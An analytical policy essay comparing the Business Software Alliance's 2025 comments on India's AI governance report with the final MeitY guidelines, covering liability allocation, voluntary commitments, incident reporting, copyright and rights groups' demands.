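# BSA's comments on India's 2025 AI governance report, compared with the final guidelines

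## India's January 2025 report and the guidelines that followed

India has no statute devoted to artificial intelligence. In January 2025 its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) published a report on how the country might govern AI and invited public comment. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association of enterprise software companies whose members include Microsoft, IBM, Adobe and Amazon Web Services, submitted comments. In November 2025 MeitY released the final, non-binding India AI Governance Guidelines. The guidelines overlap a good deal with what BSA wanted, but much of that overlap was already in the January report, before BSA commented. Judging whether BSA changed Indian policy or merely agreed with it therefore requires comparing the guidelines with the January report.

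### Two committees and a consultation

The work began in 2023, when the government set up an advisory group under its Principal Scientific Adviser. According to IndiaAI, the portal of the government's AI programme, the group's task was to develop an "AI for India-Specific Regulatory Framework". A subcommittee that MeitY formed on 9 November 2023 did the drafting. Its chair was Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the department of data science and AI at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras.

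The subcommittee's report is dated 6 January 2025. It was released the next day, according to SFIT Library's *Government panel suggests AI incident* (2025), a college library's copy of a Hindustan Times news story. Comments were first due by 27 January, but MeitY extended the deadline to 27 February. Hindustan Times had already described the report's contents in October 2024. Mishra had earlier reported, in *Govt panel for an inter-ministerial body to oversee AI regulation*, that a committee drawn from several ministries wanted a "whole-of-government approach", in which every ministry has a part in regulating AI.

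More than 2,500 submissions came in. An annexure to MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* lists the submitters by type: government bodies, universities, think tanks, industry associations, companies and individuals. It does not name them or link any change in the text to a submission. Any claim that a particular sentence came from BSA or another submitter therefore has to rest on the wording and the timing.

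In July 2025 MeitY appointed a new drafting committee of eleven to go through the comments and write the final text. Ravindran chaired it again. Two more of its members had also served on the subcommittee: Debjani Ghosh, a fellow at the government policy institute NITI Aayog, and Sharad Sharma, co-founder of the technology policy group iSPIRT. (The annexure's wording is that the subcommittee "included" these three, so the overlap may be larger.)

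Most of the other eight were officials. One of the eight was Kalika Bali, whom the annexure lists as an adviser to IndiaAI. The government's announcement, Press Information Bureau's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025), gives Bali's post as senior principal researcher at Microsoft Research India. Microsoft belongs to BSA, so a researcher employed by a BSA member helped write the final guidelines. Industry views may have reached the committee this way, but that is not evidence that BSA's own comments did. Judging by the listed affiliations, nobody on the committee represented BSA or a rights organisation.

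The annexure also contains one set of terms of reference for both committees. The committees were to recommend a framework that promotes innovation and adoption while mitigating risks, and to give industry practical guidance that would make doing business easier. If the subcommittee worked to those terms from the start, the business-friendly approach of both texts was part of the assignment and did not depend on lobbying in 2025.

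### What the subcommittee proposed

The Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organisation, noted in its comments that the subcommittee explained why it declined to define AI. The subcommittee began instead with eight principles (reproduced in Independent Directors Databank, 2025): transparency; accountability; safety, reliability and robustness; privacy and security; fairness and non-discrimination; human-centred values and "do no harm"; inclusive and sustainable innovation; and digital-by-design governance.

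The subcommittee's ideas about how to apply these principles were more distinctive than the principles themselves, which resemble those in most AI policies. It wanted regulators to look at an AI system over its whole life cycle, which it divided into development (designing, training and testing the system), deployment (putting it to use) and diffusion (what follows once many people and sectors use it). Risks differ from stage to stage, so a useful check during training may not prevent harm that appears only once the system is widely used. The subcommittee also wanted regulators to consider all the actors around a system together: the people whose data goes into it, the suppliers of that data, the developers, the deployers and the end users. A rule aimed at only one group can fail to address harm that arises from how they interact.

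The subcommittee also wanted to regulate AI partly through technology, an approach Indian officials call techno-legal. The drafting committee's slogan for this was "digital architecture enforces what law requires". Under the fuller definition in the final guidelines, engineers turn a legal requirement into a technical standard or protocol and build it into the system, so that the system cannot easily break the rule.

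The committee's worked example is the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), which India first used in finance. Under DEPA, data moves between organisations only with a consent token, a digital record of what the person has permitted. "DEPA for AI Training" would apply the same idea to the data that developers feed into models, making the use of personal data easier to audit. The committee acknowledged that privacy-enhancing technology can lower a model's performance on some benchmarks, and that controls on training data do little to control what a finished model does. It therefore also wanted audits, transparency rules and sector-specific regulation. According to the law firm Fox Mandal, the subcommittee had earlier called for periodic review of automated compliance tools to check that they are accurate and fair and respect privacy and free speech.

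The idea has since moved somewhat closer to practice. Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026) reported that MeitY secretary S. Krishnan launched a handbook on DEPA for AI Training in October 2026.

### Gaps in existing law

Much of the January report is a gap analysis, in which the subcommittee asked whether Indian law already covered the harms that people attribute to AI. It usually concluded that the law did, or nearly did. For deepfakes it pointed to the Information Technology Act, the penal code and the statute on sexual offences against children, with watermarking as a technical supplement. USISPF's *Brifer on MeitYs Report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), written for a US-India business forum, describes the stance as "light-touch", a preference for applying existing laws over making new ones because regulation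 carries costs. Sridhar (2025), in *India’s AI Governance Guidelines Report*, was less sure, and thought that several of the recommendations, if the government carried them out, might depart from the usual talk of looser regulation. There is some support for both readings, since the subcommittee proposed few new duties for companies but did propose new institutions that could later recommend some.

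On copyright, the subcommittee mostly raised questions. It observed that training a model on protected works without approval may lead to infringing output, and it suggested that rights holders might need guardrails. It also asked whether AI-generated works should receive copyright at all. It did not analyse the existing exceptions, and RegHorizon complained in its *Comment on Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (2025) that the report did not clarify fair dealing, the part of Indian law that permits limited uses of protected works without a licence.

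Section 79 of the Information Technology Act protects intermediaries, such as search engines and telecom companies, from liability for other people's unlawful content. The protection holds only if the intermediary does not initiate the transmission, choose the recipient or modify the content. The subcommittee noted that providers and deployers of AI systems cannot claim this "safe harbour" by default, since in many situations they "select or modify the content". The Hindustan Times story stressed that this was an observation and not one of the subcommittee's recommendations. In January, therefore, the government's advisers had stated a view on immunity without asking anyone to legislate on it.

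### The six recommendations

The subcommittee made six recommendations, most of them about building capacity inside government:

1. **A coordinating body.** The government should create an Inter-Ministerial AI Coordination Committee, or governance group, to bring together the authorities that deal with AI. Storyboard18's *MeitY releases AI governance guidelines report* adds that it was to be permanent. It should have both official and non-official members, so as to draw on expertise from industry and academia, and the Principal Scientific Adviser could head it.
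2. **A Technical Secretariat.** MeitY should house an advisory and coordinating office for the group and staff it with its own officials, lateral hires, young professionals and consultants.
3. **An incident database.** The secretariat should collect reports of AI going wrong, to learn which risks actually occur in India. The term "incident" was to reach well beyond cyberattacks, to malfunctions, discriminatory results, privacy violations and physical safety problems. At first only public bodies would have to report. The subcommittee "encouraged" private companies to do so voluntarily, under protocols that protect confidentiality and aim at "harm mitigation, not fault finding".
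4. **Voluntary commitments.** The secretariat should seek commitments on transparency from the whole industry, and "baseline commitments" for systems that are highly capable or widely deployed. Possible commitments included regular transparency reports by developers and deployers, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) by insiders and outsiders, and peer review by qualified third parties. They could vary by sector.
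5. **Technical measures.** The secretariat should examine whether tools such as watermarking, labelling and fact-checking can address AI risks, deepfakes among them.
6. **Legal groundwork.** A sub-group should work with MeitY on measures for a future Digital India Act, a proposed general law for the digital economy. The government had shown stakeholders a presentation on that law in 2023 but, as Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) notes, had circulated no draft.

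The coordinating group was to include outsiders as members alongside officials. Incident reporting was to be compulsory for public bodies and voluntary for private ones, regardless of how dangerous the system was. Reporting would therefore have been voluntary for a private hospital's diagnostic model but compulsory for a municipal chatbot. The word "initially" left room to change this division later.

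### The guidelines of November 2025

MeitY released the final text on 5 November 2025. *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025), a news report on LexisNexis' site, called it a "significantly changed revision" of the January document. The changes begin in the first part, which replaces the eight principles with seven "sutras": trust is the foundation; people first; innovation over restraint; fairness and equity; accountability; understandable by design; and safety, resilience and sustainability. The committee adapted them from an August 2025 report on AI in finance by a committee of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank.

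The most visible change between the two texts therefore came from another regulator's work, some months after the consultation closed. The sutras also omit privacy, which was a named principle in January, although the committee deals with it elsewhere. Innovation, which the subcommittee had qualified as "inclusive and sustainable", now takes priority over caution when "all other things" are equal.

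The second part of the guidelines contains recommendations under six pillars: infrastructure, capacity building, policy and regulation, risk mitigation, accountability, and institutions. An action plan then divides the work into short, medium and long term, without setting dates. The last part is practical guidance for companies and regulators. The committee asks companies, among other things, to obey Indian law, adopt voluntary measures and publish transparency reports. It asks regulators to avoid compliance-heavy requirements, such as licences and mandatory approvals, unless necessary. The subcommittee had avoided defining AI, but the guidelines include a glossary that defines it as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions.

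These recommendations create no legal duties for companies. When the committee writes "mandate" or "require", as it does for complaint-handling and for human oversight in sensitive sectors, it is advising the government to impose a duty. Existing laws that apply to AI, such as those on data protection, consumer rights and crime, still bind companies. The committee said that "a separate law to regulate AI is not needed" at the present stage, given the current assessment of risks, but it put new laws for emerging risks on its long-term list. Krishnan took the same position at the launch, speaking of "using existing legislation wherever possible".

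That position is now under review. *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (Aryan, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within 30 days, covering subjects including safety and restricting harm. The ministry missed the deadline and attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026), published on 6 December. The telecom regulator had already published draft guidelines on responsible AI in telecommunications on 30 October 2026, according to *TRAI & AI* (Rai, 2026), and appears to have built them on the seven sutras.

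## What BSA asked the ministry to do

BSA's *India* (2025), the filing's web page, is dated 24 February 2025, three days before the extended deadline. Most of BSA's requests follow from the position of the companies it represents, which sell software to other organisations and seldom deal with the people the software affects.

### Companies that sell to other companies

BSA (2023) described its members to Singapore's data protection regulator as enterprise software companies that serve other businesses. It had 45 members by November 2025, according to the list attached to its comments on India's draft rules for labelling AI-made content (BSA, 2025). Some, such as Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, sell general cloud and office products. Others are more specialised, such as Workday, which sells software for managing staff. The list also includes OpenAI and Cohere, which build large AI models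 and were not among the members BSA named in a 2022 Indian filing. BSA therefore represents both companies that develop models and companies that build other companies' models into their products.

Such companies may license one tool to thousands of customers, each of which chooses the task, feeds in the data and acts on the output. If a law holds the vendor answerable for every result, the vendor has to police its customers. BSA complained that under the labelling draft, developers might have to bind their licensees by contract and monitor them down the whole distribution chain, and would end up as guarantors of other companies' practices. Separate duties for developers and deployers limit vendors' exposure but shift some of it onto their customers.

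BSA also argues that business software is less dangerous to begin with. In February 2024 it told the Indian government that such software poses limited risk to user safety and public order, according to NT (2024) on the news site MediaNama. It repeated the point in November 2025, arguing that enterprise services have a different kind of user base and do not serve consumers directly. The argument is reasonable for misleading AI-made content, which BSA was discussing both times. It applies poorly to lending or recruitment, where the customer is a business but a mistake harms the applicant. BSA itself has counted decisions about access to credit among the high-risk uses of AI.

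### The six requests

The requests listed below come from BSA's own account, *India's AI Moment*, which its India country manager, Venkatesh Krishnamoorthy, wrote after the government released the final guidelines. He was listing points on which the guidelines agreed with BSA, so he would have left out any request the government rejected. The list may therefore be incomplete, and it can't be used to calculate what share of BSA's requests the government accepted.

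Krishnamoorthy also gives few reasons, so the reasons below come mostly from two earlier Indian consultations, in which BSA argued at length for most of the same positions. BSA (2021) commented on proposals by the policy institute NITI Aayog for overseeing responsible AI, and BSA (2022) responded to a paper on AI by the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI).

BSA asked MeitY for harmonised policymaking across the government, to reduce fragmentation. A cloud company's customers may include banks, hospitals and telecom operators, each with its own regulator. In 2022 BSA had urged TRAI to work with MeitY and NITI Aayog on rules from conception to implementation, so that companies would face uniform, predictable requirements. *The three pillars to a 500 billion AI future*, an article in the trade magazine Dataquest (DQIndia), reported a similar worry about a patchwork of state, municipal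 and central rules. BSA's agenda for AI adoption, which the article described, endorsed the subcommittee's proposal by asking for a whole-of-government approach "as outlined in" the January report.

BSA also wanted India to rely on existing law instead of passing a new AI statute. It had told TRAI to write AI-specific rules only where someone could demonstrate a gap in the existing framework, and offered two considerations for judging this: people should have the same protection whether a person or an automated system makes a decision about them, and companies need to know how current law applies to AI. Equal protection is more than a business argument, since it would also rule out holding automated decisions to a lower standard. But requiring a demonstrated gap puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a new rule, and that burden is heavy in a country that in early 2025 was still discussing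 whether to set up a database of AI incidents.

On role-based responsibility, BSA says that obligations, and the liability attached to them, should fall on whichever organisation can best identify a risk and efficiently reduce it. BSA expects this will often be the deployer, especially with general-purpose tools, because the developer cannot know exactly how each customer will use them.

BSA asked for a text and data mining (TDM) exception to copyright, which would let developers copy and analyse protected works without a licence. It argued in a July 2025 letter, summarised in BSA's *India* (2025), that developers need a lawful way to train models and legal certainty in doing so. It presented the exception as compatible with the legitimate interests of rights holders. BSA also runs a website for reporting software piracy, according to *Software Resources*, a page on a US government website,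 so it does not oppose copyright in general.

BSA asked India to endorse global standards for content provenance, meaning records of where a file came from and whether AI made or changed it. These records help people judge what they are looking at, and with a shared standard, companies don't have to build a separate system for each country.

The last item on Krishnamoorthy's list is "voluntary, risk-based governance". For each of the other five, he refers to something BSA had called for, recommended or consistently supported. For this one, he says only that the guidelines take a balanced approach, from transparency reports to self-certification, and leave room for innovation. BSA's support for risk-based governance is well documented. In 2022 it argued that the extent of regulation should depend on the degree of risk and on how widespread and severe the harm could be. Legal requirements would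 apply to uses that could injure people physically or seriously affect their lives, for example through access to food, water, healthcare or credit. BSA also argued that many AI systems pose little or no risk and that heavy rules for them would only hamper innovation. There is less evidence that BSA asked MeitY for *voluntary* governance in February.

### A hiring tool and three companies

An invented case shows how role-based responsibility would work. A model developer builds a general-purpose language model. A vendor licenses the model and builds it into software that reads job applications and scores them from 0 to 100. A logistics firm buys the software to help it hire warehouse supervisors, sets a cut-off of 70, and rejects everyone below it without looking at their applications. The firm interviews 80 of the 400 men who apply (20%) and 20 of the 200 women (10%). The software marks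 applicants down for gaps in employment, and more of the women have such gaps.

Under BSA's principle, the model developer has the lightest duties here. It can test its model for general weaknesses and tell the vendor about them, but it does not know that anyone is using the model to choose supervisors. The vendor knows that it is selling a hiring tool, and it decided what earns a high score. It can test whether men and women with similar qualifications get similar scores, and warn customers against rejecting people on the score alone. The employer chose the cut-off and decided not to use human review. Only the employer can see who applied and who got an interview, so it has the duty to check those results.

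The employer is clearly a deployer. In a 2023 paper, BSA gave the example of a bank using an AI system for loan decisions, which it classed as a deployer whether the bank had built the system or bought it. The vendor is harder to classify because it developed the hiring software but not the underlying model. In 2022 BSA spoke of "at least two" parties, developers and deployers. Its June 2026 primer, *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, includes a third role for companies like the vendor, the integrator, which builds a model into an application or platform.

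Even with three roles, the employer can see the difference between 20% and 10% but not what in the software causes it, and the vendor, which could find the cause, does not see the results. Dividing the duties will not help much unless the companies also have to share information with one another. A rejected applicant, who has probably heard of only one of the three companies, would also have to work out which of them had failed her.

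### Interoperability with other countries' rules

Krishnamoorthy does not list interoperability among his six points. He uses the word once, in his closing paragraph, where he welcomes the guidelines as a signal that India is looking at it more carefully. His approval does not show that BSA asked for interoperability in February. The nearest thing to such a request is the provenance item, since a global standard for marking files is a small example of interoperable rules. It is not established whether the filing went further.

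BSA probably raised international standards in its comments on the 2025 report, since it had done so before. In 2021 it asked NITI Aayog to avoid national or local standards and adopt international ones, or at least standards compatible with them. It said that inconsistent national standards act as an unintended trade barrier and make it more expensive to develop and sell AI products worldwide. It also argued that Indian companies could lead in AI only if they had access to foreign markets. BSA asked that NITI Aayog's proposed oversight body avoid conflict with the risk-based approaches of India's main trading partners and allies, including the EU and the US.

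BSA's advice to TRAI in 2022 was more practical. It recommended reusing definitions from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, and aligning Indian rules with those of international engineering and standards bodies. BSA may have repeated all this to MeitY in 2025. If so, Krishnamoorthy may have left it out because he saw no clear match in the guidelines or thought the provenance item covered it.

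### The warning about voluntary commitments

On 5 March 2025 BSA posted an extract from a news story on the Indian site Moneycontrol. In *BSA Supports Risk-Based Framework, Raises Concerns About Broad Voluntary Commitments*, Sur (2025) reports that BSA supported a risk-based framework but warned that broad voluntary commitments without clearly defined responsibilities could lead to regulatory ambiguity.

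BSA's full headline places these commitments in the "DPDP Rules", India's draft rules on personal data, probably by mistake. The Moneycontrol story's web address refers to a lack of clear accountability in MeitY's AI governance report, and voluntary commitments were one of that report's six recommendations. According to BSA's *India* (2025), BSA had also filed comments on the DPDP Rules on 27 February, so whoever wrote the headline may have confused the two filings.

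In the hiring case, for example, the AI industry might promise in general terms to test its systems for unfair bias. The model developer could take this to mean testing the model, the vendor could assume each employer will check its own results, and the employer could assume it has bought a tested product. All three would be keeping the promise as they understood it, but nobody would have compared the interview rates of men and women. If a regulator or court later treated the promise as a measure of reasonable care, the companies would learn only then what each had been expected to do.

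On this reading, the warning is compatible with support for voluntary governance. BSA objected to commitments that were broad and did not specify who was responsible, and a voluntary code can set out each party's role. The warning repeats BSA's request for role-based responsibility, but applies it to promises instead of laws. It also suited BSA's members, since a large vendor that signs a vague commitment can expect its customers to hold it to the broadest interpretation.

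The warning makes BSA's later enthusiasm harder to interpret. In the one sentence that survives from March, BSA supports a risk-based framework but has a reservation about voluntary commitments. By November, BSA was listing the framework and voluntary commitments together as one of the things it welcomed. The guidelines may have addressed its concern by then, or BSA may have chosen to emphasize where it agreed.

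BSA has not treated voluntary measures as sufficient in every country. In testimony to the US Senate, a BSA representative said of best-practice documents, including BSA's own, that "they are not enough, and legislation is needed". When it launched its policy paper *AI Policy Solutions* in Washington in April 2024, BSA (2024) called for workable national laws on AI. The recommendations it listed from the paper included *requiring* impact assessments for high-risk uses. In these assessments, a company identifies and documents the risks of an AI system. When the paper was launched in India the same month, the list of recommendations published by CXOToday omitted this one but kept risk management programmes and testing for high-risk systems. An editor may have cut it for length, but BSA had also used softer language with TRAI in 2022, when it spoke of *incentives* for companies to adopt impact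 assessments. BSA therefore asked for binding duties on high-risk AI in the US, but mostly asked the Indian authorities for restraint.

### Which requests were old

BSA had already told other Indian bodies most of what it told MeitY in 2025. The table compares its 2025 requests with its two earlier filings and with the recommendations it promoted at the Indian launch of the 2024 paper.

| Request | To NITI Aayog, 2021 | To TRAI, 2022 | Indian launch, 2024 |
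|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination across government | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Existing law first | Only in praise of a European Commission paper | Yes | Not listed |
| Role-based responsibility | No | Yes | Yes |
| TDM exception | Asked for legal certainty, not for an exception | No | Not listed |
| Content provenance | No | No | Watermarks or other disclosure methods |
| Risk-based rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |
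| Voluntary measures | Yes: advice instead of enforcement | In part: legal duties only for high-risk uses | Not listed |
| International interoperability | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some of BSA's oldest requests matched positions that an Indian body, NITI Aayog, already held. In 2021, BSA commended NITI Aayog for recognising a risk-based approach and supported its proposal for coordination between ministries and regulators. But BSA asked it to remove references to "enforcement mechanisms", a phrase in the title of NITI Aayog's working document, arguing that the technology was young and prescriptive guidelines could be counterproductive.

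These filings also gave BSA chances to influence officials well before the subcommittee began work in late 2023. Any effect they had would already be in the January report, so comparing that report with the final guidelines would not reveal it. The TDM exception is a better place to look for an effect of the 2025 filing, because BSA's earlier Indian filings had not explicitly asked for one, and the subcommittee had raised questions about training on protected works without proposing an exception.

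## Voluntary measures, liability and oversight

One can test BSA's influence on each disputed point by comparing the January report, BSA's request and the final guidelines. Where the two government texts agree, BSA at most supported a position that officials already held. Where they differ and the change matches BSA's request, the filing may have had an effect, although other submitters could have asked for the same change or the drafting committee could have decided on it independently. The comparison can't detect cases in which BSA's support kept the committee from dropping something.

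| Point | January report | BSA's position | Final guidelines | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New AI law | Existing law mostly enough | Existing law first | No separate law for now; new laws possible in the long term | Little change |
| Voluntary measures | Industry commitments, with more for powerful or widely used systems | Risk-based rules; wary of commitments without defined roles | Measures in proportion to risk; some may become mandatory | Mixed |
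| Liability | Responsibilities considered across all actors | Duties and liability by role | Liability graded by function, risk and care taken | Towards BSA |
| Complaints from the public | Redress through a future Digital India Act | No known request | Government to mandate grievance procedures | Towards rights groups |
| Incident reports | Compulsory at first for public bodies only | More consultation needed (stated after the release) | Encouraged for everyone | Looser for public bodies, same for companies |
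| Coordinating body | Officials and outsiders | Coordination across government; later, a formal industry role | Government bodies and regulators | Away from BSA |

### Duties the rights groups wanted in law

The Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF, 2025), an Indian digital rights group, wanted legislation to require external audits, algorithmic impact assessments (studies of whom a system may harm and how) and oversight of companies. It accepted that self-regulation and broad principles were helpful starts, but argued that self-regulation alone lets commercial interests override public welfare and that principles often remain "purely aspirational" without enforcement. IFF pointed to policing, credit scoring and welfare, where AI influences decisions. Market pressure is weak in some of these settings because people, such as a family wrongly removed from the welfare rolls, cannot switch to another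 provider.

IFF also doubted that existing law was enough, because lawmakers wrote it with human decision-makers in mind. IFF's examples included proxy discrimination, in which a system relies on data that stands in for a protected trait such as caste or religion. It wanted AI governance to rest on the constitutional guarantees of equality, free expression and personal liberty, and to hold both the state and powerful private companies to them. It asked for rules on the algorithms that allocate work and set pay for drivers and delivery workers.

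Like BSA, IFF favoured rules that vary with risk. It wanted stricter treatment for systems used in law enforcement or welfare than for simple chatbots, and cited the EU's AI Act as a model. BSA had told the telecom regulator in 2022 that legal requirements suited uses that could seriously affect people's lives. The two were therefore closer in principle on high-risk systems than their rhetoric suggests, though IFF wanted the law to require outside checks on companies' work straight away.

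Access Now (2025), an international digital rights organisation, was more accommodating. It welcomed the subcommittee's list of possible commitments, including transparency reports and peer review, but urged that disclosure be "mandatory and not optional for government actors as well". The phrase "as well" leaves some doubt about whether it meant to bind companies too. It was willing to let industry groups write voluntary commitments if they were required to consult others, because companies working alone would miss risks known to others. It also wanted channels for researchers and users to report errors.

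The Centre for Internet & Society (CIS) was concerned that the subcommittee had concentrated on actors' responsibilities and liabilities, and asked for rights and means of redress for the individuals affected by AI. It also proposed audits. Its 2024 survey on AI in Indian healthcare offers some evidence that these are practicable, since 77% of healthcare institutions and 64% of technology companies reported auditing or evaluating their privacy and security measures for data. The figures do not show that anyone was checking whether the AI's diagnoses were accurate or fair.

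CIS also objected to relying on an incident database because such a database records harm after it has happened, whereas a risk assessment before deployment might prevent the harm. Public bodies, which were to report first, often deploy systems that others built and may not know enough about them to recognise what went wrong.

IFF also asked MeitY to publish every submission and invite counter-comments. Publication would have let readers compare the submissions and trace requests directly instead of inferring influence from changes between drafts.

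### The case for self-regulation

Amlan Mohanty, a fellow at NITI Aayog, was the lead writer of the final guidelines. In April 2025, after the consultation closed and before MeitY appointed the drafting committee, he published *Making AI Self-Regulation Work* through the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras. He based it on policy literature and interviews with more than a dozen unnamed experts.

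Mohanty counts a scheme as self-regulation only if it meets five conditions. Firms must be free to choose whether to join, courts must not be able to enforce the rules, and breaking the rules must carry no civil or criminal penalty. The rules must also be flexible enough to suit different actors, and industry should lead with government and civil society taking part. Under this definition, a professional body could expel a member for breaking its code, but a regulator could not fine that member.

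Part of his argument is that if companies handle routine problems through their own codes, regulators can spend their limited time on high-risk cases. Voluntary schemes also draw on industry's technical knowledge, adapt faster than statutes and produce evidence about how companies behave, which can inform later rules. Companies get more predictability, and Indian firms that follow international practice may find it easier to sell abroad.

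Mohanty wanted a risk classification, based partly on incidents in India, to determine which uses of AI suit self-regulation. Some of his interviewees would have accepted voluntary rules even for high-risk applications, while others insisted on binding ones. Mohanty also wanted the government to take an active part and to offer incentives, such as making adoption of a code a condition for public contracts. That condition is hard to reconcile with his own requirement that participation be voluntary, since a company that sells mainly to the state could hardly refuse.

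He proposed replacing legal enforcement with transparency reports, self-certification, voluntary audits and monitoring by industry peers. These measures work best on companies with a public reputation to protect. A company that sells hiring software has a reputation among employers, but the applicants its software rejects may never learn the company's name.

Much of this reached the final text. The drafting committee cites the paper when discussing voluntary frameworks and describes them in terms close to Mohanty's conditions. It recommends "financial, reputational, technical, and regulatory incentives", the same four kinds he listed, and most of his accountability measures also appear. The paper could therefore explain why the guidelines contain more on voluntary measures than the January report did, even if BSA's filing had no influence.

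Mohanty had written that self-regulation should not be considered a precursor to binding rules. But the committee treats voluntary compliance as "a first step" and expects that regulators may make some measures mandatory baseline requirements as the industry matures. It also left his procurement condition out of its examples of incentives, which are access to regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials with some legal immunity), certification, technical help and venture capital.

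### What the final text provides

There is little sign that BSA influenced the position on a separate AI law. CIS noted that MeitY secretary S. Krishnan had said in January 2025, before BSA filed, that the ministry was in no hurry over an AI framework and that existing law was sufficient for the time being. The drafting committee kept that position but said there was an "urgent need" for a comprehensive review of gaps in the law. It gave the example of the law against prenatal sex selection, which predates AI models that read medical scans and could be used to find out the sex of a foetus.

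The committee's list of laws against AI harms also gives some support to IFF's argument. For discrimination by recruitment tools, it includes four statutes on disability, transgender people, wages, and atrocities against Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes. None is about religion, which IFF had specifically raised. The list is only illustrative, but it doesn't show that existing law covers the whole problem. The action plan schedules the review of gaps for the short term, amendments for the medium term and new laws for the long term.

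The amendments that MeitY's committee wants include one to the Information Technology Act of 2000. The Act defines intermediaries broadly enough to include cyber cafes, and the committee found it unclear how that definition applies to systems that generate content themselves. It recommends clarifying how the Act classifies AI systems, what developers, deployers and users must do, and how liability applies to them. In January, the subcommittee had observed only that AI companies could not count on immunity for unlawful content.

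Clearer roles suit BSA, but the amendment could leave some of its members without immunity. The drafting committee thinks the immunity probably does not extend to many systems that generate or modify content. A company that only hosts a customer's document might keep its immunity, but it might lose it if its software writes the document.

Of these provisions, the one on graded liability moves most clearly towards BSA's position. The committee wants responsibility to depend on an organisation's function, the level of risk it could foresee, and its due diligence (the care it took to prevent harm). BSA's principle deals mainly with function. Under the committee's approach, two employers that misuse the same hiring tool could face different liability if only one had tested its results.

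Other sources could also account for this change. The subcommittee had already discussed liability across the whole chain of actors, and according to Fox Mandal it had suggested digital "consent artefacts" to help establish chains of liability. The drafting committee also drew on the Reserve Bank committee's report, which recommended a "tolerant" attitude to first-time or one-off errors by AI in finance. The drafting committee noted that recommendation with some caution, adding that the rule of law is paramount and that each sector's regulator should decide on enforcement. BSA may have reinforced an approach that the committee was developing from other sources.

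On voluntary commitments, the final guidelines only partly address BSA's warning about undefined responsibilities, which Sur reported in March. The committee scales the measures to risk, so low-risk applications may need only basics such as transparency reports and a complaints procedure, while those in health or finance may need more. But its practical guidance gives a single list of measures for "any person involved in developing or deploying AI systems". Under that list, a model developer and a hospital that buys a finished product should both publish transparency reports evaluating the risk of harm in India. The committee suggests some contents for these reports, such as red-teaming results and steps to mitigate risk, but does not say which organisation should report what.

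On grievance procedures, the final guidelines came closer to the rights groups' position. The subcommittee had mentioned redress mainly as an aim of the future Digital India Act, but the final recommendations include a mandate for grievance procedures. The committee wants these to be easy to find, available in several languages and formats, and free of retaliation. It also says companies should respond within a reasonable time and use the complaints to improve their products. This meets part of CIS's request, although Mohanty had also favoured such procedures as a way to protect consumers.

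Enforceable redress is still some way off, because the government would first have to impose a duty to provide it. The committee also wants companies' complaint systems to stay separate from the national incident database. Unless someone links them, a regulator could miss a pattern that is obvious in a company's complaints.

IFF wanted compulsory external audits and impact assessments, but the guidelines require neither. The committee lists third-party audits as one way to support voluntary compliance, and treats impact assessments as something companies might publish in a transparency report. IFF wrote in The Wire after the release that binding duties for high-risk systems were among the concerns it and others had raised in the consultation. The guidelines impose no such duties, though the committee leaves room for stricter sectoral rules and advises the government to require human oversight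 in sensitive sectors.

### BSA's three complaints

BSA praised the guidelines but had three reservations. One was that industry had no formal role in the AI Governance Group (AIGG) or the Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC). BSA thought this could limit practical insight and make implementation less efficient.

The subcommittee wanted its coordinating body to include non-official members and outside experts. The drafting committee instead suggested an AIGG chaired by the Principal Scientific Adviser, with 14 named government institutions as members: five ministries and departments, seven regulators and sectoral bodies, and two advisory bodies. It describes the list as illustrative. The change went against BSA's interests and against Access Now's request that the coordinating body take input from academics, civil society and researchers. The list also omits the labour ministry,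 despite IFF's concern about gig workers.

The complaint is weaker for the TPEC, whose members are to be experts in fields such as engineering, law, public administration and national security. The committee reserves no seats for industry but does not exclude people who work there. Sectoral regulators remain responsible for enforcement, so a seat on either body would bring influence over policy but not control over individual cases.

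CIS, by contrast, warned that bringing industry experts into the proposed secretariat risked regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. It suggested capping the share of industry representatives, requiring full disclosure of experts' affiliations and giving places to civil society. The final guidelines keep industry off the suggested AIGG but contain no equivalent safeguards for the TPEC, where employees of AI companies could still sit as individual experts.

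BSA's second complaint was that the committee had given little detail on incident reporting. It argued that even a voluntary scheme raises difficult questions about what caused an incident, who was responsible and how the scheme overlaps with other reporting duties. The committee did describe the basic design. A national database would draw on local ones run by regulators or other authorised bodies, all using a standard format. Organisations and individuals could report, confidentiality would protect organisations that report on themselves, and the system would encourage reports "without the threat of penalties". BSA did not need to push for confidentiality or a no-blame approach because the subcommittee had already proposed both.

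In its main text, the committee uses an OECD definition under which an incident leads to a specific harm, but its glossary also includes malfunctions that could cause harm. If a hospital's AI puts a patient in the wrong queue and a nurse corrects the mistake before it causes harm, the event is an incident under the glossary but probably not under the OECD definition. The committee does not say whether an authority could use a company's confidential report against it in a separate investigation.

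BSA was also right to worry about overlapping reporting. India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, issued directions in 2022 that require organisations to report cybersecurity incidents within six hours. The drafting committee notes that this covers AI built into cloud platforms, financial technology or critical infrastructure. The Reserve Bank's committee has proposed separate reporting of AI failures in finance. If an attacker corrupted the data behind a bank's fraud detector, the bank might have three places to report to, including the national database. A shared format could let one report serve all three, but the drafting committee does not promise that.

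Research by the committee's chair, Balaraman Ravindran, may provide some answers. The guidelines cite a forthcoming paper by Ravindran and Geetha Raju, *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India*. A paper with the same title covers how to identify an incident, how to report it and who is responsible for managing it, which are close to the questions BSA raised.

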